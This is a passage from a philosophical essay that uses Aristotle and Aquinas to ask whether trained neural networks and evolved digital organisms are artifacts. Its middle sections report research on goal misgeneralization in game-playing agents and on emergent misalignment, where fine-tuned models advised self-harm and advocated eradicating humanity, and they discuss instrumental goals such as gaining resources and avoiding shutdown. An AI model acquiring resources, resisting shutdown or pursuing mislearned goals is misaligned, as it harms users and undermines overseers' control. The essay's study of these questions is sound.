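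Aquinas extends this to everything that does not come about by chance. In the part of the *Summa Theologiae* on God's ideas, he argues that an agent cannot act for the sake of a form unless it already has a likeness of that form. Fire has the likeness by nature, and so produces more fire. A builder has it in his understanding, as an exemplar, or pattern, of the house.

A trained network seems to fit none of these descriptions. The optimizer does not resemble the network it adjusts the way one fire resembles another. Nobody had the rotation method in mind before Nanda and colleagues found it in their addition network. Chance is a poor explanation too, because engineers can repeat a training procedure and expect another working network.

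How far a trained network departs from the rule depends on how much a maker has to know. In *God's Ideas*, Aquinas says that a builder cannot conceive a house without a proper conception of each of its parts. He says this to argue that God has an idea of every creature, so he may be requiring more knowledge than a builder needs. No builder knows every fibre in his beams, but the fibres belong to the matter, which nature supplied, and Aquinas also holds that a craftsman causes only the form of his work. The engineers who train a network, however, do not know its form.

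### "A thing that translates"

An engineer who sets out to make a translation system has at least a general form in mind, such as "a thing that turns French into English". Perhaps knowing that general form is enough to make the system, and the engineer need not know the details.

Aquinas discusses a similar case in *Question Three*, from his disputed questions on truth. Some thinkers held that God intended only creatures in general and that other causes made them differ. Aquinas objects that anything an agent does not intend is, for that agent, a matter of chance. If someone wants to make a triangle and doesn't care how large it is, its size is unintended. Likewise, if nature intended only to produce an animal, it would be a matter of chance that the animal was a horse.

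The comparison with the triangle supports the engineer's claim to have made the network, because a triangle of accidental size is still a triangle that somebody made. But "a thing that translates" is more like "an animal" than "a triangle". A figure can be a triangle whatever its size, but a translator has to work in some definite way, and training determines which. Aquinas denies that a genus has an exemplar separate from that of its species, since nobody can make an animal that is no particular kind of animal. He also says that a craftsman who thinks about a house only through its genus and properties does not yet have practical knowledge of it, which requires considering everything the house needs in order to exist.

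The engineer could answer that we sort artifacts by what they do. A pendulum clock and a quartz clock are both clocks, and a customer who orders a clock has asked for something definite. Knowing that a clock tells the time is enough to order one, but to make one, a clockmaker must also know about pendulums or crystals. Engineers do make translation networks, so they must have practical knowledge of something, namely how to train a network.

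### Can a test serve as the pattern?

A maker's exemplar can be outside his mind. In *The Procession of Creatures from God*, Aquinas says that a craftsman gives matter a definite form by looking to an exemplar, which he may see outside himself or conceive in his mind. The error measure is likewise outside the engineers' minds, and they write it down exactly before training begins.

A locksmith can make a key for a lock he has never seen inside. He puts a blank key in the lock, turns it until it jams, files it where the pins have marked it, and repeats this until the lock opens. He does not know the key's shape when he starts. The marks guide his filing much as gradients guide changes to a neural network's weights. The key is plainly an artifact, and the pattern that determines its shape is outside its maker, in the lock.

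A lock determines almost everything that matters about its key, but an error measure usually leaves much more open. The addition network first achieved low error on the training pairs by memorizing them, and later by using rotations. Weight decay helped determine which method it used. The measure was therefore a check on the result, like a customer's trial of a finished clock. Aquinas defines an exemplar as a form that something imitates because an agent who has fixed the end in advance intends the imitation. The error measure is not an exemplar in this sense, because a network with low error passes the test without imitating the measure's formula.

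A harder test might leave fewer possibilities. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that fewer internal representations work well enough for many tasks than for a few, so networks that learn many tasks should become more alike. Aristotle would recognize this reasoning as hypothetical necessity, which is what must be so if an end is to be reached. A saw, for example, must be made of something hard if it is to cut wood. In the extreme case, only one organization could do the job, and whoever set the job would have fixed the form without knowing it, like someone who writes down an equation and leaves a machine to solve it. The form would then be definite, as Aquinas requires, but it still would not exist in anyone's mind.

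### Human writing as the pattern

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict what people wrote, and engineers choose the texts with that in mind. This looks like Aquinas's example of a painter who makes a portrait by deliberately imitating a sitter outside himself. The comparison is a good account of the model's behaviour. For example, the model writes English because people wrote its training texts in English.

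A portrait resembles its sitter only on the surface, but its surface is its whole form. A network's form is internal, and texts contain no layers or features. The training texts could be the pattern for the network's organization only if something inside the network matched something in the texts or in the world they describe.

Huh and colleagues looked for a match of this kind between vision models and language models, using pictures and captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they listed the other pictures that a vision model represented as most similar to it, and they did the same for each caption with a language model. They then counted how often the two lists contained matching pictures and captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its lists matched those of the vision models. They also compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, data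 and training objective. Models that did well on many tasks resembled one another, while weaker models varied more.

Huh and colleagues hypothesize that the models agree because pictures and texts are both projections of one underlying reality, which models recover better as they grow and learn more tasks. They named the hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. They add that models trained on different kinds of data may never agree completely, because different senses carry different information. Touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

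If this explanation is right, the pattern behind a language model is ultimately the world rather than human writing, because the network's organization reflects the world through writers' descriptions of it. The network's form would then have a source, but not the kind Aquinas requires. He observes in *Question Three* that painters often produce a likeness of someone they didn't intend to paint, and he denies that such a picture was formed according to that person. An engineer who trains a model on text alone doesn't normally intend it to group captions as a vision model groups pictures, so the resemblance is accidental as far as the engineer is concerned.

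Rusnak (2025), in *Representing Beauty*, thinks "Platonic" is the wrong name for the hypothesis. He calls networks' representations hylomorphic because he thinks networks learn an order that exists in physical things and not in a separate realm of ideals. He also gives people a larger role, arguing that their writing, art, photographs and captions put human representations into the data and help models learn faster. He compared how several vision models represented photographs that people had rated for beauty, and the models' representations were more alike for the beautiful photographs than for the others. One model had learned from images alone, so captions can't be the whole explanation. But photographers choose and frame their subjects, and a clear composition may simply be easier for any model to represent.

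Later tests considerably narrowed the original claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why larger models can look more alike than they are. First, wider models represent each item by more numbers, and several standard measures then give higher similarity scores, even for unrelated models, unless the researchers also use more items. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs and two 48-layer models offer 2,304, so deeper models have many more chances to score highly by luck.

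To correct for both effects, they repeatedly shuffled the items so that, for example, each picture went with the wrong caption, and measured the similarity again each time. They counted only similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced. After this correction, the trend towards greater overall similarity largely disappeared, but agreement about nearest neighbours remained. For unrelated models, two lists of the 10 nearest items out of 1,000 would overlap by about 1% on average (10 divided by 999), and the real overlap was significantly above chance. However, the distances did not match across models, even for close neighbours.

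Gröger and colleagues named their revised claim the "Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis" after the discussion of relatives in the *Categories*, not after Aristotle's account of matter and form.

The revised claim has its own difficulties. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that if models converged as Huh and colleagues' idealized argument implies, they would also agree on the distances between items, which counting shared neighbours cannot show. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the surviving measures and the failed ones differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to, and doubts that the models alone explain the agreement, since a representation also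 depends on the items researchers feed in. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects to the phrase "statistical model of reality" because, if the model of reality is inside the network, either networks literally have knowledge or the phrase is a metaphor.

Two networks can group pictures in the same way but compute those groups by different methods. The evidence suggests that the data, or the world behind them, determine part of how a network represents things, but it does not show that they determine the rest of its organization. The training texts are therefore a pattern for much less of the network than the sitter is for a portrait.

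### Bricks and baskets

Perhaps Aristotle and Aquinas were wrong about ordinary craft. In the 1950s the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon attacked the usual account of brickmaking, in which a worker imposes a shape on passive clay. Somebody first has to prepare the clay so that it will fill a mould evenly and hold together as it dries. The mould is material too, and somebody has to build it and treat it so that the clay does not stick. When the worker presses the clay in, pressure spreads through the clay until the walls of the mould stop it. For Simondon, the clay takes its form through this exchange of forces. He thought that only someone who ordered bricks and stayed outside the workshop would see brickmaking as bare form meeting bare matter.

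Tim Ingold, a British anthropologist, makes a similar argument about baskets. He argues that a basket gets its curve as the weaver repeatedly bends the willow and it springs back, rather than from the weaver copying a finished basket in her head. If people generally make things this way, it is not surprising that engineers begin without a complete form.

Simondon's example shows that clay contributes more than Aristotle's picture suggests, but the brickmaker still knew the brick would be a rectangular block of a certain size. Ingold's basket is a better case, because its exact shape was not settled in advance. The weaver does, however, see and feel the shape as it develops and adjust her work to it, and by the time she finishes she knows how the basket goes together. Ingold gives us a reason to drop the condition that the maker must know the form beforehand, but engineers usually don't know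 a trained network's form even after training it.

Ingold's argument also creates a difficulty for people who use it to defend the ordinary view of networks. He wants to weaken the contrast between making and growing, and he thinks that baskets, too, grow in a sense. Anyone who accepts this can call a network grown, but will have to say the same of a basket.

### An antenna that nobody drew

In 2006 NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission with antennas that a computer search had designed. Engineers at the agency's Ames Research Center specified that an antenna had to fit into a small space, work at the mission's radio frequencies and send a strong enough signal in certain directions. Their program started with random instructions for extending and bending a wire. It scored each resulting shape by simulating how it would transmit and receive, then made altered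 copies of the better designs. After many rounds, it produced a shape that looked like a badly bent paper clip. When the planned orbit changed, the engineers changed the requirements and ran the search again.

The engineers had a general form in mind, "an antenna that transmits like this", and they had a scoring formula. They had no examples of good antennas for the program to copy, so it relied on a simulation of radio physics where a language model relies on training data. Nobody conceived the shape before the search produced it, yet hardly anyone would deny that the antenna is an artifact.

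However, the search produced a design, not an antenna. The design consisted of the lengths and angles of a few pieces of wire, so a person could read it, and the engineers could calculate how the shape would perform. They may not have been able to explain in a sentence why one bend was better than another, but they knew every part of the form before anybody bent the wire. So the antenna on the satellite meets even the strict requirement that the builder conceive each part, and only its design came about without an exemplar.

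A network's file of weights is something like a design too. When a company loads the file onto another machine, it intends the new copy to match the old one exactly. Aquinas allows a pattern to be outside the maker, so each later copy has an exemplar. But the company follows it as a scribe might copy a text in a language he can't read, and the original file had no earlier file to imitate. The network and the antenna have similar histories until the search ends. After that, the antenna's makers could grasp its whole form, which the network's makers usually cannot do.

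### Do engineers have an art?

At the start of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle contrasts art with experience. A person with experience knows that a certain remedy helped Callias, Socrates and others when they had a certain disease. A person with the art of medicine judges that it helps everyone of a certain constitution, such as bilious people with a fever, and also knows why. Aristotle says that experience is no worse than art in practice, and that experienced people succeed more often than those who have only theory, because a doctor treats a particular person, such as Callias, rather than mankind in general.

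By this standard, engineers have an art of training. They know why a gradient step of a suitable size lowers the error, and why weight decay favours solutions with small weights. Their knowledge of what training produces inside a large network is mostly experience. For example, Bansal and colleagues found that more mathematical text in pretraining made later reward training more effective. This is a general judgement about a kind of case, so it goes beyond remembering what worked last time, but it is closer to knowing that a herb brings down fevers than to knowing how it does so.

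Another sign of art, for Aristotle, is that people who have it can teach it. Engineers teach one another to train networks, and some publish their procedures in full. A student who follows such a procedure can produce a working model without knowing any more than the teacher about how it reaches its answers. In Aristotle's account, manual workers may act without knowing what they do, "as fire burns", because a master-worker knows the causes. When engineers train a network, the optimizer does the manual work, and the engineers know why the error falls but not how the resulting network will be organized.

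Aristotle also thinks that art develops out of experience, so engineers may later gain the knowledge they lacked when they made a network. Researchers who trace a network's method after training are looking for the causes its engineers did not know, and they could use what they find to design later networks.

Engineers know what a network is supposed to do, and they choose means that are likely to produce it. The texts they collect also give them a pattern for much of its behaviour. But they do not conceive of each part of its form, so the network fails Aquinas's strict requirement. Any feature of its organization that the task and the data do not determine is accidental from the engineers' point of view, like the size of the triangle.

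Papandreou distinguishes artifacts from things that art merely causes. A critic might put the network's organization in the second group, with the carpenter's sawdust, but the network needs its organization to do the job the engineers made it for, whereas the carpenter could do without the sawdust. The organization is more like the shape of the locksmith's key, which opens the lock although the locksmith did not know that shape when he began. He can see the whole shape once he has finished, whereas engineers usually cannot take in a network's organization, but the strict requirement concerns only what a maker conceives beforehand. If every artifact had to meet that requirement, the key would not be an artifact either, but that would not make it a natural thing.

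## Abilities and goals that nobody intended

Some trained networks have abilities that nobody set out to give them, and others pursue a goal different from the one their developers had in mind. A locksmith, by contrast, knows what he wants a key to do, even if he may not know its shape until he has filed it. These cases challenge the view that all of a network's ends come from its makers or users, since it is hard to impose an end that one has never thought of. But an unintended result isn't necessarily an end of the network's own. It could be a coincidence, a side effect of something people did intend, or a mistake.

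### Luck, spontaneity and mistakes

Aristotle, in *Physics, Book II*, imagines a man who is collecting money for a feast. The man goes somewhere for another reason and happens to get some of the money there. He would have gone on purpose if he had known. His actual reason could have been almost anything, such as wanting to see a show or to avoid somebody. (In the version that Fourie tells, he goes to the market for vegetables and meets a debtor, who repays him.)

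Aristotle's example of chance is a man who goes to the market for some other reason, meets his debtor there and is repaid. Some people denied that anything happens by chance, because the man had an ordinary reason for going. Aristotle replies that this reason causes the payment only incidentally, as a flute player causes a house if the builder happens to play the flute. The payment is due to chance because the man could have gone there to get it but did not, and because the result is unusual. If he always or normally went there to collect money, getting it would not be chance. Similarly, we attribute frequent rain to coincidence in summer but not in winter.

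Aristotle reserves "luck" for beings that can choose deliberately, and uses "spontaneity" as the wider term. If a horse escapes harm by going somewhere, but didn't go there for safety, its escape is spontaneous but not lucky. By this definition, engineers who discover a useful ability in their network may be lucky, but the network can be lucky only if it can deliberate.

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle explains why health can come about by chance while a house cannot. A doctor may start a cure by warming the patient, but warmth can also arise without a doctor, and the body can then complete the cure itself. Stones cannot finish a house by themselves, and neither can a network's weights finish their own training. But a doctor who rubs a patient's leg to ease a cramp might happen to cure something else, and an optimizer that people run for one purpose can likewise produce an ability they did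 not intend.

Mistakes differ from chance. A doctor who pours out the wrong dose had a purpose and failed to achieve it. Aristotle thinks nature can fail in the same way, and explains monstrous births as failures of a purposive process. A mistake therefore implies a right result, which in art depends on what the artist was trying to do.

### Fourie on side effects and coincidences

Fourie uses these ideas to explain what AI researchers call instrumental goals. These are aims such as acquiring resources, gaining power or avoiding shutdown, which would help a system achieve almost any other goal. Fourie concedes that the empirical evidence for them is limited, and asks what kind of thing they would be.

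A bed has one imposed end, but Fourie thinks an AI system has several. Its developers train it towards one objective, a company deploys it for another, and each user wants something else. These ends may conflict, and perhaps nobody has considered how they fit together.

Some unintended behaviour then follows by hypothetical necessity, meaning that the system's purpose requires it, as a saw's purpose requires it to be hard. Aristotle says that a wall's materials are necessary because the wall exists to provide shelter. He rejects the explanation that the wall is there because heavy stones naturally sink and light timber stays on top. Suppose, similarly, that training rewards long-term planning and a company then runs the system where resources are scarce. Fourie argues that acquiring resources can become necessary for the system's task even if nobody listed it as a goal, in which case the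 system would not be malfunctioning by acquiring them.

Other unintended behaviour is accidental. The training data, a user's request and a limitation of the infrastructure each have their own explanation, but together they may produce something that nobody aimed at, just as two men on separate errands may meet by chance and one may repay the other a debt. Fourie thinks artifacts are especially open to such surprises because they have no inner principle that keeps them to their intended function, whereas a horse's form prevents it from turning into a cow.

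Fourie concludes that instrumental goals are features of these systems and should be managed rather than eliminated. One suggestion is to make systems plan over shorter periods, so that they have less need for resources or self-preservation.

"Necessity" is too strong a word for most of these cases. A saw has to be hard, but a system can often finish a task without acquiring extra resources, which only make success more likely. Aristotle distinguishes what an end requires from what makes it easier to achieve well, and most instrumental goals seem to belong to the second kind. Engineers may also be able to remove these goals rather than just manage them. If a behaviour depends on an end and an environment, changing either may remove it, and shortening how far ahead a system plans would work this way.

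Fourie also starts from the view that AI systems are artifacts with imposed ends, so the account shows how a Thomist could explain unintended behaviour but gives no independent reason to think the Thomist is right.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of a network that stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The researchers used rewards to train networks to play simple video games with computer-generated levels. In one game, CoinRun, the player starts at the left and earns points only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the network usually ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding enemies and obstacles on the way.

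| Game | In training | In the test | What the network usually did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Went to the right-hand end |
| Maze, first version | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze, second version | A yellow line to reach | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem (89% of 102 trials) |
| Keys and Chests | Rewards for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

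A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), indicates how little the coin mattered. A baseline player that ignored the coin still got it 55.5% of the time. A normally trained network got it only 3.63 percentage points more often, and the paper suggests the difference may just reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also found that the CoinRun network's moves could conflict with its own estimate of reward as well as with the developers' goal. The network has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest at the wall that ended the level, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the network went through it and kept moving right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, although the critic estimated less reward on the other side.

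When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the network became much more likely to go for it. In a separate paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the last fifth of each training level, and the network could then find coins anywhere in a level.

### Bad advice that spread

Language models can acquire an ability that nobody made a target. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting human writing, which includes the speech of villains and swindlers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four models with publicly available weights and found internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening a single feature made as many as 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned, meaning roughly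 harmful or hostile to people. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with the features and found recurring stories about villainous characters and domination.

To predict novels well, a model has to predict what their villains say, so it needs to be able to speak as a villain even if nobody wanted it to have that ability. This is a better example of hypothetical necessity than acquiring resources, because the ability is part of what the imposed end requires.

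The same features may explain a stranger result, called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o only on computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated eradicating humanity.

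OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains that models learn to act like different types of people, including careless or misleading ones. Training on wrong answers in one area can bring out such a character in all areas. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect under many other conditions, including reward training. Vetter and colleagues add that training on bad examples strengthened the villainous features, and that adjusting individual features brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

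Character may not be the whole explanation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemistry answers from the website Stack Overflow. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-rated answers caused some. Further training of any kind may weaken the good behaviour that earlier training produced.

A network can write insecure code or give bad financial advice without being broadly hostile. But broad hostility may be the easier way to reach a low error, as Soligo and colleagues found in earlier work that Zhang and colleagues cite. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice using different schedules for changing the step size. No schedule produced a model that gave equally risky financial advice but behaved noticeably better on other subjects.

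### Too regular to be chance

The main objection to treating such results as accidents is that they keep recurring, and Aristotle holds that what happens always or for the most part is not due to chance. Langosco and colleagues report that their networks behaved consistently across training runs with different random numbers. Wang and colleagues found emergent misalignment in many settings.

Aristotle uses this rule to argue that nature has ends. Our front teeth regularly come up sharp and our molars broad, which he says is too regular to be coincidence. Since he holds that things are either coincidental or for an end, he concludes that teeth are for an end. He is answering the view that teeth come up this way by coincidence and that animals with useful teeth simply survived. A defender of the "grown" view could argue in the same way that if a network's goals are too regular for chance, and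 no engineer intended them, perhaps the end is the network's own.

Emergent misalignment is too irregular to support this argument. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models further on 13 sets of examples and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on questions outside the subject of the training. They calculated a model's score as (*r′* − *r*)/(1 − *r*), where *r* and *r′* are the shares of its answers that showed bad behaviour before and after the further training. A rise from 60% to 80%, for example, scores 0.5, because it covers half the distance to 100%.

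Average scores ranged from 0.565 for one model to 0.001 for another. The lower score may be due to a training method that reached only part of that model's unusual architecture, and the higher score may partly reflect a general loss of ability. Deception rose at least slightly in every model, but changes in other behaviours depended heavily on the model and the examples. Training on insecure code, which began this line of research, produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across the eight models on the original study's eight questions. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each set of examples, so they could not measure how much results would vary between runs.

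In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. After forty safe examples, the model seemed to stop misbehaving and to resist further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid improvement disappeared, and they could make the model misbehave again. Unlike an olive stone's tendency to become an olive tree, the pattern depended on a superficial feature, the length of the training answers.

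The CoinRun result is more regular, but regularity across training runs shows only that the runs share a cause. If a bell founder's mould has a crack, every bell cast in it will have the same ridge. The crack may have appeared by chance, but the ridge on the hundredth bell did not, and it has no purpose either. Repeated training runs share an architecture, a reward and a set of levels. In CoinRun the levels seem to have mattered most, since changing 2% of them greatly changed the result.

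The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who attributes these recurring goals to chance. It does not show that they are ends, because Aristotle's choice between coincidence and purpose omits results that occur regularly but serve no purpose. In *On the Generation of Animals*, he himself says that an eye is for something but that its being blue is not. Similarly, toast that slides off a table usually lands butter side down because of the table's height and the speed at which the toast turns, not because it is meant to land that way.

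### Side effect or mistake?

Hypothetical necessity explains part of the CoinRun result. In the training levels, a player had to go right to reach the coin, so a network with the imposed end of getting coins had to learn to go right. In Keys and Chests, a network had to collect keys to open chests. But in the CoinRun test levels, going past the coin served no end that anybody had given the network, and in the Keys and Chests test levels, half the keys were useless. An imposed end can explain why a network acquired a habit without explaining why the habit continues when it defeats that end.

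A mistake in the art of training explains this better. Mistakes can be as regular as successes. Aristotle's doctor slips once, but a doctor who has copied a dose wrongly into his notebook will give every patient the wrong dose. Someone who wanted a network to collect coins would make such a mistake by training it only on levels where the coin was at the right-hand end, because reaching the coin and reaching that end would always coincide. Varying the coin's position corrects the mistake.

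Langosco and colleagues fixed the coin's position to see whether this would happen, so they made no mistake. The same is true of researchers who train models on bad advice to study the consequences. The goal the model learns is a result they were looking for, although it would be a failure for a company that wanted a helpful assistant. Whether something is a mistake depends on what the makers want, as with Kripke's calculator.

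The maze with the yellow gem is harder to explain in this way. In training, the network could find the yellow line equally well by its colour or by its shape. The mistake was to leave that choice open, but this does not explain why the network favoured colour. Something in its architecture, its images or the training procedure must have caused the preference. A defender of the "grown" view should look for evidence of an inner tendency here, where the makers' purposes do not determine the result. They would still have to show that the tendency was towards something good for the network, and not just towards what was easiest to learn in training.

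### Is a learned goal still an imposed end?

Nobody intended the CoinRun network to learn the goal of reaching the end of the level rather than the coin, so the engineers did not impose this goal as a carpenter imposes a bed's purpose of being slept in. Even if the goal derives from an end the engineers did impose, as Tabaczek says, that would not settle whose end it is, any more than it does for a sheepdog's herding. If the learned goal is not imposed, it is either the network's own end or not an end at all.

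Langosco and colleagues offer a mathematical test for whether a network is pursuing a goal. They compare how well two kinds of explanation predict the path *τ* that it takes:

*p*<sub>agent</sub>(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *R*) *η*(*R*)

*p*<sub>device</sub>(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *d*) *η*(*d*)

The first line adds up the probability of the path under every possible goal *R*, weighted by *η*(*R*), how plausible that goal was to begin with. The second does the same for mechanisms *d* that act without a goal. If the first total is larger, the path counts as goal-directed. The researchers tested this on a small grid in which any open square could be the goal. A player that reliably went to the square where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. For one that had memorized a route and got stuck when its starting point changed, the probability was 0.067.

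This test helps distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, but a heat-seeking missile that turns away from an aircraft to follow a flare would probably pass it too. The missile's behaviour is organized around reaching the flare, though its makers did not want it to hit flares and hitting one does the missile no good. The missile's designers knew that it followed heat, whereas nobody told the CoinRun network to go right, but this difference concerns only how the two came to have their goals.

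Langosco and colleagues compare their networks to humans. Evolution favours those who leave descendants, but people care more about things like food and love than about how many descendants they have. If eating is our own end even though evolution "selected" us for leaving descendants, a defender of the "grown" view can ask why moving right is not the network's own end.

An Aristotelian can answer that food is good for human beings because it keeps them alive and healthy, and that a starving man is badly off whatever anyone trained him to want. Reaching the right-hand end of a level does not maintain or complete the CoinRun network. The network would be in the same condition if its character stood still, and if a researcher retrained it to collect coins, we would have no reason to say that it had lost something it needed.

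A learned goal of this kind is closer to the carpenter's sawdust in Papandreou's account, but unlike sawdust, it is part of how the finished product works and can organize a long series of well-chosen moves. So not everything a network does serves an end imposed by its makers. A Thomist can still say that every end the network has is imposed, and that some of its regular and skilful behaviour serves no end.

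## Whether evolved digital organisms are made or alive

The CoinRun network gains nothing by reaching the end of a level. Some other programs, which artificial life researchers call digital organisms, have unplanned abilities that do benefit them, by enabling them to make more copies of themselves. They copy themselves with occasional errors, and the variants that spread fastest come to outnumber the rest. In some experiments with digital organisms, people do not supply even a measure of success, so they specify less than engineers do in gradient training. If leaving things unspecified could turn a product of art into a living thing, we should expect it to happen in these experiments.

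### Langton's programme

Christopher Langton, the American computer scientist who named the field of artificial life, points out in *Artificial Life* that biologists have only one example of life to study, so they can't easily tell which of its features are essential and which are accidents of history on Earth. He proposes creating other examples, as chemists make compounds that don't occur in nature, to extend biology from "life-as-we-know-it" to "life-as-it-could-be".

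Langton thinks this is possible because mathematicians had already separated the "logical form" of a machine from its material. He writes that a computer without a program is "like formless matter", and that once given a program it behaves like the machine the program describes. The language is close to Aristotle's, but Aristotle held that each form needs a suitable kind of matter. Langton (1986) had argued that the "molecular logic" of life could exist in a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that change state according to their neighbours' states.

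Langton followed the mathematician John von Neumann, who first imagined a machine floating on a pond among spare parts. The machine follows a description of itself to build a copy, then copies the description and attaches it to the new machine. Von Neumann later moved the design to a cellular automaton, where the machine doesn't have to collect parts. He admitted that this had "thrown half of the problem out the window", perhaps the more important half, because it no longer explained how real matter makes up the parts. Langton replies that the remaining half is the more interesting one for a general theory of life.

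Olson (1997), in *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, distinguishes three claims about artificial life. The "weak" claim is that programs can model living things and teach biologists about them. The "strong" claim is that people can use computers to create real organisms, which might be robots or chemicals in a test tube. Olson is most interested in a bolder claim, which he calls Computer-Generated Life, that someone could create an organism just by programming a computer. Langton hoped for this, although he denied that the computer itself would be alive or that life is a computation.

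### Tierra and its parasites

Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, wanted "to synthesize rather than simulate life". In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he counts a system as living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution. He built Tierra, a computer simulated in software, and wrote an 80-instruction program for it. This "ancestor" could only copy itself, and Ray had originally written it to debug the simulator.

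The ancestor finds the markers at its beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It then requests a block of memory of that length and copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time. When the ancestor divides, the copy receives its own simulated processor. Ray put one ancestor into a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. The system flipped bits at random, about one for every 10,000 instructions executed, and more often during copying.

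In Tierra, a single flipped bit can produce a parasite. The ancestor's copying routine begins with the marker 1100, and the whole program ends with the marker 1110. If an error changes the first marker into the second, the program measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, and its offspring lacks the copying routine. This offspring cannot reproduce alone, but Tierra lets programs run, though not overwrite, each other's code, so the parasite can use a neighbour's copying routine. It also takes less time to copy because it is shorter.

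Programs of 79 instructions then appeared that resisted these parasites, followed by parasites of 51 instructions that got round the resistance. "Hyper-parasites" took over a parasite's processor and made it copy them instead. The University of Delaware's Messenger reported that the smallest creature had 22 instructions and could reproduce almost six times faster than the ancestor. Ray told the newspaper he had had no idea such types would arise.

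Ray observes that in most simulations of evolution, the simulator selects and copies the candidates. NASA's engineers evolved their antenna this way too. In Tierra, the creatures' own instructions do the copying, and the system has no formula for judging which creatures are best. The parasites' short length therefore serves their own spread, and Ray neither planned nor needed it.

### A logic function that nobody wrote

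In 1993 Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created a similar system, Avida, at the California Institute of Technology. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that researchers using Avida can choose tasks and give extra processor time to organisms that perform them, which speeds up those organisms' reproduction.

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to test Darwin's claim that complex organs develop through simpler stages. They wrote the ancestor by hand. It had 50 instructions, needed only 15 of them to copy itself, and could perform no logic functions. They rewarded organisms with extra processor time for performing any of nine logic functions. The hardest, called EQU, compares two strings of 32 bits and gives a 1 wherever they match. Avida's language has only one logic instruction, "nand", and EQU must use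 it at least five times. The reward doubled with each use that a function required, so the easiest functions doubled an organism's supply of processor time and EQU multiplied it by 32.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU in another 50 populations, and it never evolved, although these populations tried more variants on average. (The language model that Sun and colleagues trained on programming puzzles also needed partial credit before it could solve any.) In one population that the researchers traced in detail, EQU appeared after 111 steps of mutation. The step before it had destroyed a simpler function and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. The first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions and needed 35 of them to do so.

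Eight of those 35 instructions came from the hand-written ancestor, and the other 27 arose by mutation. Nobody planned the combination, but the researchers did choose to reward EQU. That choice makes Avida closer to gradient training than Tierra is. It also makes Avida like dog breeding, where people choose which dogs will have puppies. On Feser's view, a breeder's choices don't turn a dog into an artifact, because the dog's tendencies are its own. We therefore can't tell from the researchers' rewards alone whether an Avida organism is an artifact. We also need to know whether it has a nature that the rewards could draw on.

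### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both begin with a replicator that a person wrote. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started instead with a "soup" of 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. In their language, ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, including two that copy a byte from one place to another. The system repeatedly joins two strings at random, runs the result as a program, and separates them again. A string can therefore rewrite itself or its partner, and nothing rewards it for doing so.

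In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. Takeovers were about as common when the researchers switched off random mutations. When they stopped the runs after 128 rounds, only 3 in 1,000 had a takeover, so lucky starting strings could not explain most takeovers. The researchers concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another.

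Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, revise that conclusion, and two of them had worked on the earlier paper. In 2024 the researchers could detect replicators only after they had spread. The newer study tests each program directly, by running it beside random strings for five generations and checking how much of it survives. Mostly using a slightly different version of the language, the researchers compared ways of finding a first replicator:

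| Method | Programs tested, on average, before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Strings that interact in the soup | 5 million |
| New random strings, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| New random strings, with instructions making up half the bytes on average | 450,000 |

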